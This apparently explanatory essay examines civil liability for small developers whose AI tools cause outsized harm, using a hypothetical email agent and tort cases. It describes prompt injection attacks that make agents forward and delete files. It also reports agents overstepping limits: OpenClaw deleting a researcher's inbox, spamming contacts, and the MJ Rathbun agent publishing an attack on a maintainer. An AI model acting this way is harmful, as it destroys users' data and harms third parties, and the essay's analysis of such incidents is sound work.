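# Developer Liability When a Small AI Tool Causes Harm Far Beyond Its Intended Use

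## Small AI tools and the basic rules on who pays for harm

Developer liability is the part of civil law that determines when the people who build a product must compensate those it harms. Its application to artificial intelligence is new. Legal scholars have written mostly about narrow systems, such as those in self-driving cars and medical devices, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which deals with the large companies behind general-purpose models. Small developers are individuals or tiny teams who release AI tools with little money, no legal staff and often no commercial aim, so they resemble neither carmakers nor large AI companies. They may spend a few weekends on a tool, give it away, and then learn that it has caused far more damage than they could pay for.

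### How one person's tool gets wide reach

Small developers rarely train the AI models their tools use. They usually rely on an upstream developer, the company or group that trained the model, which either sells access over the internet or releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter. Even well-funded firms use upstream models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents, which are programs in which a model selects and carries out actions through software tools. Nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google respectively. The selection rules favoured large and popular products, so the index does not represent hobby projects, but a hobbyist is even less likely than those firms to be able to train a competitive model.

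A small developer can add very little to the underlying model. In *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe!*, the AI educator Andrew Ng suggests giving a model a tool such as disk access or web search, describing a high-level task in plain language, and letting it run. The program then alternates between calling the model and carrying out the action it selects, up to a limit set by the programmer. Ng calls the result "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable", and cautions that hardly any commercially valuable agents work this way, because reliable ones need much more code to guide each step. He had models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 in mind, and stronger ones have since overtaken them. The free software package he recommends began as a weekend project. *TinyAgents* (2025), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, was inspired by a post by Julien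 Chaumond that presented a working agent "in 50 lines of code".

A developer can publish a tool at almost no cost, without a factory or a shop, by putting its code in a public repository, an online folder from which anyone may copy it. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reported that developers uploaded code to GitHub, the biggest site of this kind, 17.9 billion times in a year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reported that by September 2026 more than 40% of pull requests, GitHub's term for proposed changes to a project, started with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March. These counts include both companies and hobbyists, so they don't show how many small developers there are, but they do suggest that writing the code is no longer what holds a lone developer back.

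A mail tool needs access to the user's mailbox, and once the user grants it, the tool can read, send and delete much of what the user could. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a minor case from Australia in which a user asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's spot. Agents also process text written by strangers, who can plant instructions in it that the model then follows, which security researchers call prompt injection. Worry about agents with broad permissions rose sharply in early 2026 with the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

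### The parties in the chain

Six parties can be involved in a harmful event. The upstream developer trained the model, and the small developer built the tool on top of it. The host, such as GitHub or a cloud company that rents out computers, stores the code or runs the model for others. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the tool for its own purposes. A malicious third party may turn the tool against the people who rely on it. The victim suffers the loss and may never have heard of the tool. One party can fill two of these roles. For example, a business that installs an agent and loses its own files is both deployer and victim.

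Staufer and colleagues describe a chain of dependencies, from model providers to end use, in which "no single entity bears clear responsibility". Part of the problem is that no one in the chain can see all of it. In their account of agent platforms for businesses, the platform cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. A small developer faces both problems, because it cannot see into a model that someone else trained and often has no contact with the people who install its tool. Open models make responsibility even harder to assign. In an example from Axios, a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it in the cloud, and harms another company. The model's maker, the cloud provider and the business could each blame the others.

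### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim compensation. In the United States, judges rather than legislatures developed most tort law, and it is largely state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists its three purposes as compensating people for injuries, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. These rules apply to new technology even without a statute written for it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes tort liability as applying unless a law removes it, and adds that no American law does so for software as such.

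Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. Lawyers divide the elements in slightly different ways, but a common list has five: duty, breach, factual cause, scope of liability and damage.

Duty is the defendant's legal obligation to be careful towards the claimant. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, a person or company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. A victim can therefore sue a developer they never dealt with. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that kind. Duty is rarely disputed, but Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, thinks some courts might find no duty where a free AI service injures distant people whom nobody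 could have foreseen at its release.

Breach means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In deciding what was reasonable, courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. The standard is objective, so a newly licensed teenager must drive as carefully as a professional. Choi applies the same standard to AI, so that everyone who builds models, from "unpaid hobbyist to paid expert", must know what a reasonably prudent builder would know. Ignorance of a common technique is no excuse, but builders don't have to adopt research that is too new to have become established practice.

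Factual cause requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. If an AI tool deleted a file, the tool's part in the loss is usually clear. It is harder to tell whether the missing precaution would have prevented the loss, since a carefully built version of the tool might have failed in the same way.

Scope of liability, which older texts call proximate cause, limits which consequences of a careless act the defendant must pay for. Because almost any act has effects that continue indefinitely, the law excludes injuries too remotely linked to the act and harms of an unforeseeable kind. An intervening act by someone else, such as a hacker, sometimes breaks the link between the defendant's act and the injury.

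Damage means an injury that the law recognises. Carelessness alone is not enough, so a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may be fined but owes no compensation. Bodily harm and property damage are the standard cases, and resulting lost wages or medical bills also count. Under the economic loss rule, negligence law generally gives no compensation for financial loss, such as lost profits, that is unconnected to injury or property damage, partly because judges fear that such claims would have no end. Choi notes that data-breach cases have become a prominent exception.

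Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a person whose dynamite throws rubble onto a neighbour and the owner of a pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. Both must pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. The law reserves strict liability for a few activities that remain dangerous to others even when done carefully.

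Product liability makes commercial makers and sellers answer for harm from defective products. The claimant generally has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time, and that the defect caused the injury. American lawyers usually describe this liability as strict, but the label fits only part of it. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its blueprint (such as a bottle with a hairline crack), from design defects, where the blueprint itself is flawed, and from failures to warn. Most courts weigh the risks of a product's design against its benefits and apply a reasonableness test to missing warnings, so both inquiries come close to negligence. Software flaws are mostly design defects, because every copy is the same.

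An employer can be liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their jobs, even when the employer did nothing wrong. When an employee installs an AI tool in the course of their job, the deployer is therefore the organisation as well as the employee.

### The mail-agent example

An invented case lets us compare the rules on the same facts. A hobbyist writes an agent that tidies mailboxes. It runs on a large AI company's model, sorts and deletes clutter, and moves messages to the right folder or forwards them to the right colleague. The hobbyist publishes the code for free in a public repository, under a standard open-source licence with an as-is disclaimer, a term stating that the software comes without warranty and that its authors accept no liability.

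An employee at a medical clinic installs the agent on a work account. Later, an unknown sender sends a message containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them, forwarding patient files to an outside address and deleting the originals. As a result, one patient misses treatment and is injured, and the clinic loses income.

| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Total loss to patient and clinic | $10 million |
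| Everything the hobbyist owns | $50,000 |
| Cost of adding a confirmation step, in the hobbyist's work | $4,000 |
| Chance of such a loss without the step | 1% |
| Chance of such a loss with the step | 0.2% |

With the confirmation step, the agent would show the user what it was about to delete or forward and wait for approval. Some risk remains because people approve requests without reading them. The percentages are assumed for this example and are not estimates of how often real mail tools fail.

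Asking the user to confirm a risky action is an ordinary precaution. Among the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, three command-line agents ask for explicit confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments. Six business agents can act without human involvement once an event such as a new email triggers them. A hobbyist looking at respectable products in 2025 would therefore have found some with this safeguard and some without it.

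### Who should pay, and what that does to care

The first question is who should bear the loss. The hobbyist's savings would cover only half of one percent of it. That makes the hobbyist judgment-proof, meaning too poor and too little insured to pay what a court might award. Whatever a judge decides about fault, others will bear at least $9.95 million of the loss. They could include the company that trained the model, the site that hosted the code, the clinic, or the sender of the message, if found. If none of them pays, the patient and the clinic will each bear whatever losses their own insurance doesn't cover.

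The choice of rule may also affect how much care small developers take. Lawyers who favour liability usually expect it to make products safer. In Sharkey's account, the prospect of paying damages leads producers to test more and add precautions before release. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the main rule for general-purpose models but warns that fear of lawsuits can discourage staff at the companies that build them from investigating and disclosing risks. Both are writing chiefly about businesses with revenue to protect. The hobbyist has no revenue and can do $4,000 of unpaid work, release the agent as it stands, or keep it off the internet. The last option protects the clinic from this tool but also prevents other people from using it to tidy their mailboxes.

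## Reported incidents involving small AI tools and open models

Several real cases resemble the mail-agent example, but none matches it fully. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant mentioned above, is the closest match and the best documented. In the other cases, an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, two individuals released AI programs that produced abusive material, and two large models spread beyond their makers' control. Lone programmers did outsized damage long before AI, most famously with the Morris worm of 1988.

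### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 and renamed it several times, so early reports call it Clawdbot or Moltbot. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* that he made the prototype in an hour by prompting an AI model. On his personal site, steipete, Steinberger called it a "playground project". He had spent 13 years building a PDF software company, with a reported €100 million exit in 2023, and could absorb server losses of up to $10,000 a month on OpenClaw. He therefore had much more to lose in court than the hobbyist in the mail-agent example. But he worked alone, and he told an interviewer that serving as his own legal and security team had brought him close to deleting the project.

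OpenClaw's intended use includes what the hypothetical mail agent does. Its website first advertises that it clears the user's inbox and sends emails, then mentions calendars and flight check-ins. The program runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp. By early February 2026, more than 145,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is much like bookmarking it publicly, and it had drawn two million visitors in a week. That summer, when announcing its new foundation, the project reported 4.5 million new "claws", or copies of the agent, every week. That figure doesn't show how many copies stayed in use.

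Steinberger supplied only part of what each user runs. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model comes from a company such as Anthropic or Meta, the user decides which accounts and files the agent can access, and strangers write many of the add-ons.

#### Security findings

Researchers began finding weaknesses in OpenClaw as soon as it became popular. In late January 2026 the security firm DepthFirst discovered that a malicious website could steal a user's login token and take full control of the agent, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) reported that another researcher, Matvey Kukuy, sent an OpenClaw agent an email containing harmful instructions, and the agent acted on them at once. This is the same attack as in the mail-agent example, except that Kukuy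 was only demonstrating it and nobody lost patient files.

Many users had also left their agent's control page open to the internet. Anyone who found such a page could read months of private messages and every password the agent used, according to Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester cited by Krebs on Security (2026). The internet-scanning firm Censys counted 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January, as quoted by SecurityWeek. By August, *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cited reports of more than 500,000 copies facing the internet, of which over 15,000 were directly exploitable. Nobody has published a count of how many exposed copies were attacked.

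Steinberger thinks the alarm was overdone. In a post on OpenClaw's blog, he wrote that the project had received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, and that his team had closed 746 of them as invalid. The team rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Many of them were only about the agent's ability to run commands, which is an intended feature. The figures aren't independent, because the team was judging its own work, but Steinberger also conceded real faults, including bugs in login checks and in the steps where users approve an action.

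Steinberger also objected to *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and produced some serious failures. He wrote that the researchers had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad access, whereas he had designed OpenClaw for "one trusted person per agent". His objection is fair where people share an agent with strangers, but it is much weaker for email, since any stranger can write to the owner. Steinberger accepts some of this. In a talk that AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* summarised, he said that any agent combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out carries a structural risk, though he thinks stronger models have become better at ignoring planted instructions.

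The add-ons, called skills, consist mostly of plain-language instructions that direct the agent to use certain tools, and anyone can publish one on a public registry called ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that the registry grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days. About 78% had neither a star nor a comment, so there was no visible sign that anyone had looked at them. About 85% of the readable skills contained wording that pointed to sensitive actions, such as running commands or using passwords. Such wording is normal in useful skills and doesn't make them malicious.

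ClawHub relies on three automated scanners to catch harmful skills, and they gave conflicting verdicts on 38% of the skills that all three had checked. Xiong and Zhang had two experienced reviewers judge 180 skills by hand, and the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of those the reviewers thought needed attention. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills with complete records, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry. Steinberger reported that the system had also wrongly marked some skills as suspicious, and that his team had handled around 460 appeals from their authors in one month.

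#### Accidents and losses

The accident that drew the most attention happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, in February 2026. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she first tried the AI agent OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, with an instruction to check with her before acting. The trial went well, so she let it work on her real, far larger inbox. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw condenses the earlier part of a long session, and Yue's instruction was lost when it did this. The agent began deleting her mail rapidly. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

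Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the number in the hundreds. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told a technology conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. Claw Times, a site that covers OpenClaw, wrote that it had nearly done so. Nobody reported a financial loss, and Yue blamed her own "rookie mistake".

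Yue's case is relevant to the confirmation step in the mail-agent example because her own confirmation step was only a sentence in the text that the model processed. A check in the program's code that blocks every deletion until the user approves it cannot vanish when the session gets long. The hobbyist's $4,000 of work would have to go into building such a check.

Other OpenClaw users had smaller accidents. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave the agent access to his text messages, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd described the program as half-baked and released too early. His contacts were third parties who had never agreed to use OpenClaw, though the messages were only a nuisance to them.

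According to Claw Times, which was summarising a Business Insider report, one user asked Steinberger for a refund after spending more than eight hours setting up OpenClaw to work on confidential board documents and finding invented data and wrong calculations in the results. The user had paid nothing. Steinberger posted the request on X, offered to return everything the user had paid, and agreed that an OpenClaw agent had very likely written the request. When a commenter objected that many countries' laws provide remedies for damage, he pointed to the licence, which contains an as-is disclaimer. The user apparently never tested the disclaimer's legal force.

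The largest sums came from crime around the project. While Steinberger was changing the program's original name after a trademark dispute, scammers launched an unrelated cryptocurrency called $CLAWD. Its total market value reached $16 million before he disowned it and the price collapsed. Binns reported that the scammers made millions, but the coin's market value does not measure buyers' losses. In another case, an attacker slipped a malicious package into an official update of Cline, an AI coding assistant, and the update installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Krebs on Security traced that attack to instructions hidden in the title of a bug report that an AI agent had processed for Cline.

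Code that Steinberger had neither written nor chosen also harmed OpenClaw users. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes an attack on Axios, a popular code package. The attacker stole the package maintainer's publishing credentials and released a malicious version, which ran on some machines that hosted OpenClaw. Steinberger said in his talk that OpenClaw didn't use Axios directly, and that the package had come in through connections to Slack or Microsoft Teams.

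#### The foundation and the absence of lawsuits

In mid-February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would move OpenClaw to a foundation. The OpenClaw Foundation is now an American non-profit with full-time staff, and its major donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan. Steinberger used to put out every release alone, but a foundation employee now shares that work. Some defaults remain weak. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, includes a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach, but users have to switch it on. The licence has not changed. Someone harmed in December 2026 could seek redress from a foundation with donors as well as from Steinberger, who was the only option in January.

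As of early December 2026, there seems to be no reported lawsuit against Steinberger or the foundation over harm done by an OpenClaw agent. This is weak evidence that nobody has made a claim, because people often settle small disputes privately. The agent lawsuits that did make news had a much richer defendant. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state sued in November. Liability for autonomous agents' actions was still an open legal question that autumn, and Anthropic warned of it as a risk, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

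### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh, who had never installed it, of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library that scientists use to draw charts. He had rejected a code change from the agent because the project had set that task aside for human newcomers, and the agent then looked into his past work before publishing the post. Shambaugh described the episode on his blog, and outsiders could check the main facts because the agent's post and the rejected change were also public.

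The agent was built on OpenClaw. Its operator later came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment, and denied ordering the attack. The operator said they had given the agent a personality file that encouraged strong opinions and included an instruction not to back down, and had then mostly left it alone. The agent switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. Nobody can verify the operator's denial, which matters because an order to attack would make this an ordinary case of one person smearing another.

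The incident harmed Shambaugh's reputation, and nobody has estimated the harm in money. The agent posted an apology. Shambaugh invited the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and did not announce a lawsuit. To sue the operator, he would first have had to find out who they were. Steinberger's identity was publicly known, but he had supplied only the general-purpose framework.

### DeepNude and GPT-4chan

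DeepNude was a desktop app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. An anonymous programmer who called himself Alberto built it on pix2pix, an open-source image method from university researchers, and trained it on about 10,000 pictures of naked women. He offered a free version that covered its output with a watermark and a $50 version with a smaller mark. The news site Motherboard reported on the app in late June 2019, and he withdrew it within about a day. He said he had expected only a few sales and that the chance of misuse was too high.

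Withdrawing the app did little good, because people who already had it posted copies and altered versions online. GitHub removed some of these, but in 2020 the security firm Sensity found a service on the messaging app Telegram that apparently ran on a version of the same software. Its users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. No prosecution or lawsuit against Alberto became widely known. The app's only function was to make such images, so it is hard to call this harm beyond the intended use, although its scale seems to have surprised him.

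Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, created GPT-4chan in 2022. He started with GPT-J, an open-weight language model from the volunteer group EleutherAI, and trained it further on several years of posts from a 4chan forum known for racist and extremist talk. He then let bots running the model post on the forum, and within a few days they had written about 30,000 messages without telling readers that they were bots. He also published the model on Hugging Face, which first restricted access and then blocked downloads, after the model had been downloaded more than a thousand times.

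Hundreds of AI researchers signed a letter condemning the project. Kilcher replied that it was a prank and had done little harm, given what people on that forum already wrote. Nobody documented an injury to a particular person, and no lawsuit seems to have followed. EleutherAI's role is more interesting for liability, because it had released a general model and had no say in what Kilcher trained it to do.

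### Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and their variants

The makers of the next two models had far more money than any hobbyist, but the models are included here because small developers build on models like them. The start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, working with academic researchers and the company Runway. The model generates images from text descriptions and runs on a good home computer. Its licence forbade unlawful and harmful uses, and the standard software came with a filter for sexual images, which users could disable by editing a line or two of code.

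Users soon began to train variants of Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, including some that depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants for making images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% depicted women, from celebrities to people with small Instagram followings, and many of the descriptions indicated that the variants were meant for making sexual images without consent. Someone could make a variant in 15 minutes from about 20 photographs. The counts also include variants of Flux, a later rival to Stable Diffusion, and the download figure doesn't show how many images people made or whether anyone else saw them.

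Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images have sued Stability AI over its use of their pictures in training, but the women shown in fake images gained nothing from those suits.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta sent takedown requests, but hobbyists had the model running on laptops within days. Two US senators wrote to Meta that June to ask how it had assessed the risk of misuse. No one has traced a measured loss to the leak, and Meta released its next version, Llama 2, much more openly in July 2023.

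### Sorting the cases by mechanism

Four mechanisms account for most of these events, and some cases involve more than one.

| Mechanism | Cases | Whose act led most directly to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected popularity | OpenClaw's exposed control pages | Users who installed it without securing it |
| Excessive permissions | Yue's inbox, Boyd's messages, the matplotlib attack | The deployer who gave the agent access and little supervision |
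| Deliberate misuse | Malicious skills, the Cline attack, DeepNude | A criminal or an abusive user |
| Modification by others | GPT-4chan, image variants of real people, copies of DeepNude | The person who altered or reposted the software |

When a tool becomes popular, its existing faults affect more people, and its new users know less than the early ones did. The maintainer may also get more security reports than they can handle. Steinberger said that he used to drop everything for a security report, which was annoying five times a year and impossible fifteen times a day. Most projects never become popular, so a developer can't sensibly prepare for it, but they can choose defaults that are safe for careless users from the start.

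A developer's own care probably matters most when excessive permissions cause the harm. Yue and Boyd both gave their agents broad access, and the software let the agents use all of it. A check in the code or a limit on the number of messages would have taken little effort to add and would have worked without changing the model. The hobbyist's confirmation step is an example of such a check.

Precautions in the code help less against deliberate misuse, and hardly at all against modification, since anyone who alters the software can remove them. The developer's main remaining choice is whether to release it. That choice was easy with DeepNude, which had no innocent use, but harder with Stable Diffusion, because illustrators use the same weights as people who make fake nudes of real people. After release, the original makers could not remove copies. Hosts such as Civitai and Hugging Face could,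 but the banned variants soon appeared elsewhere.

### Limits of the incident record

These reports can't show the rate of harm because they have no denominator. At the growth rate OpenClaw itself reports, if one in every 10,000 new agents had destroyed its owner's email, 450 inboxes would have been ruined each week. The press reported a handful in all of early 2026. Either such accidents are much rarer than that, or most victims never told a journalist. The sources also don't compare agents' mistakes with those of office workers, who deleted the wrong emails and sent files to the wrong people before agents existed.

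Reporters and researchers also tend to pick out dramatic events. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views largely because her job was to keep AI under control, and an accountant who lost the same emails would probably have gone unnoticed. Many warnings about OpenClaw, such as SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* (2026), come from companies that sell security products, while the most detailed defence comes from its creator. Both sides know the software well and have something to gain from how people see it.

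The loss figures are the weakest part of the record because no insurer, court or auditor has checked any of them. None of the cases includes a verified loss anywhere near the $10 million in the mail-agent example, and none includes a patient who was physically harmed. The example is a plausible combination of things that have happened separately.

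## Foreseeability and the limits of responsibility

Suppose the patient and the clinic sue the hobbyist, and a court accepts that leaving out the confirmation step was careless, even for an unpaid amateur. The hobbyist can still argue that nobody who writes an inbox tidier expects it to injure a patient. Courts have no general rule that makers pay only for harm within a product's intended use. They ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen. "Far beyond the intended use" can mean that the victim, the type of harm, the way it happened, or its extent was unexpected, and the legal results differ a lot depending on which it was.

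### Victim, type, manner and extent

The leading American case on unexpected victims began when two railway guards in New York helped a running man onto a moving train and knocked a small, newspaper-wrapped parcel of fireworks from his arms. The explosion knocked over some scales many feet away, which hit a waiting passenger, Helen Palsgraf. A jury awarded her $6,000, but the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, threw out her claim by four votes to three. Cardozo (1928), in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, reasoned that the guards may have wronged the parcel's owner but had not been careless towards Palsgraf, because nothing about the parcel warned them of danger to someone so far off. When she asked for a rehearing, the court answered in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928) that she would have lost even if she had stood nearer, because nobody knew that the parcel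 contained explosives.

Judge Andrews argued in dissent that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, so anyone a careless act hurts may sue if the connection is close enough to count as proximate cause. He admitted that no formula determines how close it must be. American courts have borrowed from both opinions since.

The classic cases on unexpected types of harm arose from a fire in Sydney Harbour in 1951. The crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship taking on fuel there, carelessly let furnace oil escape into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled that the ship's operator did not have to pay for the fire, because the foreseeable damage was fouling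 by oil. Forty years earlier an English court had taken the opposite approach, making a ship's charterers pay for the whole vessel after a dropped plank unforeseeably ignited petrol vapour in the hold.

The owners of two other ships damaged in the Sydney fire also sued, and in 1966 they won. Their evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small but real risk of fire, and that stopping the leak would have cost nothing. The wharf owner had good reason not to prove this, because its own welders had kept working above the oil. The more foreseeable the fire was, the more careless the wharf owner looked, and in New South Wales at the time a claimant's own carelessness defeated the whole claim.

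The clinic is in a similar position to the wharf owner. If it argues that everybody knew about prompt injection, it has to explain why it let an employee connect such an agent to patient files. Most American states would now reduce the clinic's damages for that decision rather than deny them. The patient, like the shipowners, can argue that the risk was well known without drawing attention to any fault of their own.

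American courts increasingly frame the question in terms of risk. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 29 of the Third Restatement (2010) limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. The Restatement gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, which is careless because the child may shoot someone. If she instead drops the gun on her foot and breaks a toe, the hunter isn't liable. This test usually leads to the same result as a foreseeability test, but it ties the inquiry to a particular precaution. In the mail-agent example, a court would ask what the confirmation step was supposed to prevent.

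It matters much less whether the harm happened in an unexpected way. Cardozo wrote that someone who launches a destructive force may be liable even if it "pursues an unexpected path". In a British case from 1963, workmen left an open manhole in Edinburgh with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked one in. The lamp exploded, which nobody could have predicted, and he was badly burned. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were what one would expect from a child playing with a paraffin lamp.

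Courts rarely excuse a defendant because the harm was greater than expected. A careless driver who bumps a pedestrian with an unusually fragile skull pays for the fracture, even though most people would have had only a bruise. Courts extend this idea to property damage. In 1959 a badly moored ship broke loose on an icy river in Buffalo, hit a second ship, and drifted with it into a drawbridge that the city's crew had failed to raise. The wreckage and ice dammed the river and flooded land for miles upstream. A federal appeals court held in 1964 that those responsible had to pay for the flooding, because it was the same general kind of damage, caused by the same forces, that made careless mooring dangerous.

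| What was unexpected | Usual effect | The patient | The clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | May excuse | Never used the agent, but office mail is full of other people's affairs | Installed the agent, which forwards mail to colleagues and so suits workplaces |
| Type of harm | May excuse | Bodily injury from a mail tool is open to argument | Lost and leaked files are what the confirmation step guards against |
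| Manner | Rarely excuses | Hidden instructions led to the deletion, where one might expect an ordinary mistake | The same |
| Extent | Almost never excuses | The injury may be far worse than anyone expected | The losses may be far larger than anyone expected |

It is unclear whether the developer is responsible for the patient's bodily injury. Cardozo expressly left open what should happen when an act that threatened only property unforeseeably injures a person. If the purpose of the confirmation step was to stop people losing newsletters and invoices, a missed treatment, like the child's broken toe, appears to fall outside the risk the precaution was meant to address. But people also arrange medical care by email, and a tool that deletes work mail will sooner or later delete something on which someone's health depends. A jury could accept either account. The hobbyist's own records may decide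 the question, because public repositories preserve bug reports and replies, and a developer who has answered a report from a hospital can't credibly say that hospitals were unforeseeable.

### When a criminal causes the harm

The unknown sender behaved worst in the mail-agent example, and the hobbyist will argue that this breaks the link between the missing precaution and the loss. But under Section 449 of the Second Restatement (1965), if the likelihood that someone will act in a certain way is one of the hazards that make the defendant careless, that person's act does not free the defendant from liability, even if it is a crime. For example, a caretaker who leaves the street door of a block of flats unlocked can't blame the burglar alone, because the reason for locking the door is to keep burglars out.

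The confirmation step guards against the model's own mistakes and against instructions that strangers plant. Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack on OpenClaw by email in early 2026, so anyone who released a mail agent after that would struggle to show that a malicious sender was not a foreseeable hazard. Courts judge foreseeability by what people could have known at the time, so a developer whose code is much older would have a better case.

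*United States v. Stevens* applied the same logic to an extremely dangerous material. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in 2001 after someone sent anthrax through the post. His widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax had come from an Army laboratory with poor security. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to take reasonable care against theft and misuse. It did not decide whether the laboratory had been careless. Ramakrishnan applies the case to companies that store dangerous model weights without protecting them properly. A mail agent is far less dangerous than anthrax, so the case helps the patient only by showing that a thief's crime doesn't automatically end the inquiry into liability.

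Courts are much more reluctant to hold a seller liable when the buyer misuses an ordinary product. Car dealers know that some customers will drive badly, yet courts have ruled that dealers have no duty to check whether customers hold a licence. The Third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, explains that society has traditionally accepted the retail sale of cars and firearms as normal. Judges therefore want to consider the public-policy effects of a whole category of claims before they let juries decide whether a particular shop should have screened a particular customer.

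Ramakrishnan gives two comparable cases for AI. One model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet. Another sends bulk email so efficiently that a criminal reaches many more computers with malware. It seems wrong to make the developer pay simply because the release made these crimes possible. Both cases are arguments against strict liability for misuse, but Ramakrishnan leaves open how far liability for negligence should extend.

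The mail agent resembles the unlocked door more than the car sale. The attacker, who was not one of the hobbyist's users, exploited a weakness in the tool to harm the people who relied on it. A confirmation step would have protected them without restricting honest users. The comparison would change if a spammer had downloaded the agent to forward stolen mail, or if another programmer had copied the code, removed a confirmation step the hobbyist had built, and published the altered version. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold an original developer strictly liable when a university carelessly retrains the developer's model for medical diagnosis, unless there was some reason to distrust the university.

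Some people in the industry would assign liability differently. Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that it should attach only to specific implementations built for particular customer needs, and never to the base models underneath. Ramakrishnan finds it indefensible to exempt model developers from all liability for misuse. Ng's rule would also hurt small developers. The hobbyist's mail agent is a specific implementation, so the hobbyist would remain liable, while the model developer, the only party in the development chain with real money, would not.

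### How broadly to describe the harm

Lawyers can make almost any accident look foreseeable or unforeseeable by describing it in less or more detail. Anyone can foresee that software may lose data, but nobody could have foreseen that one message would make the agent forward one patient's file, delete the original and cause that patient to miss an appointment. Section 29 contains no rule for choosing between such descriptions and leaves the choice to the judgement of courts and juries.

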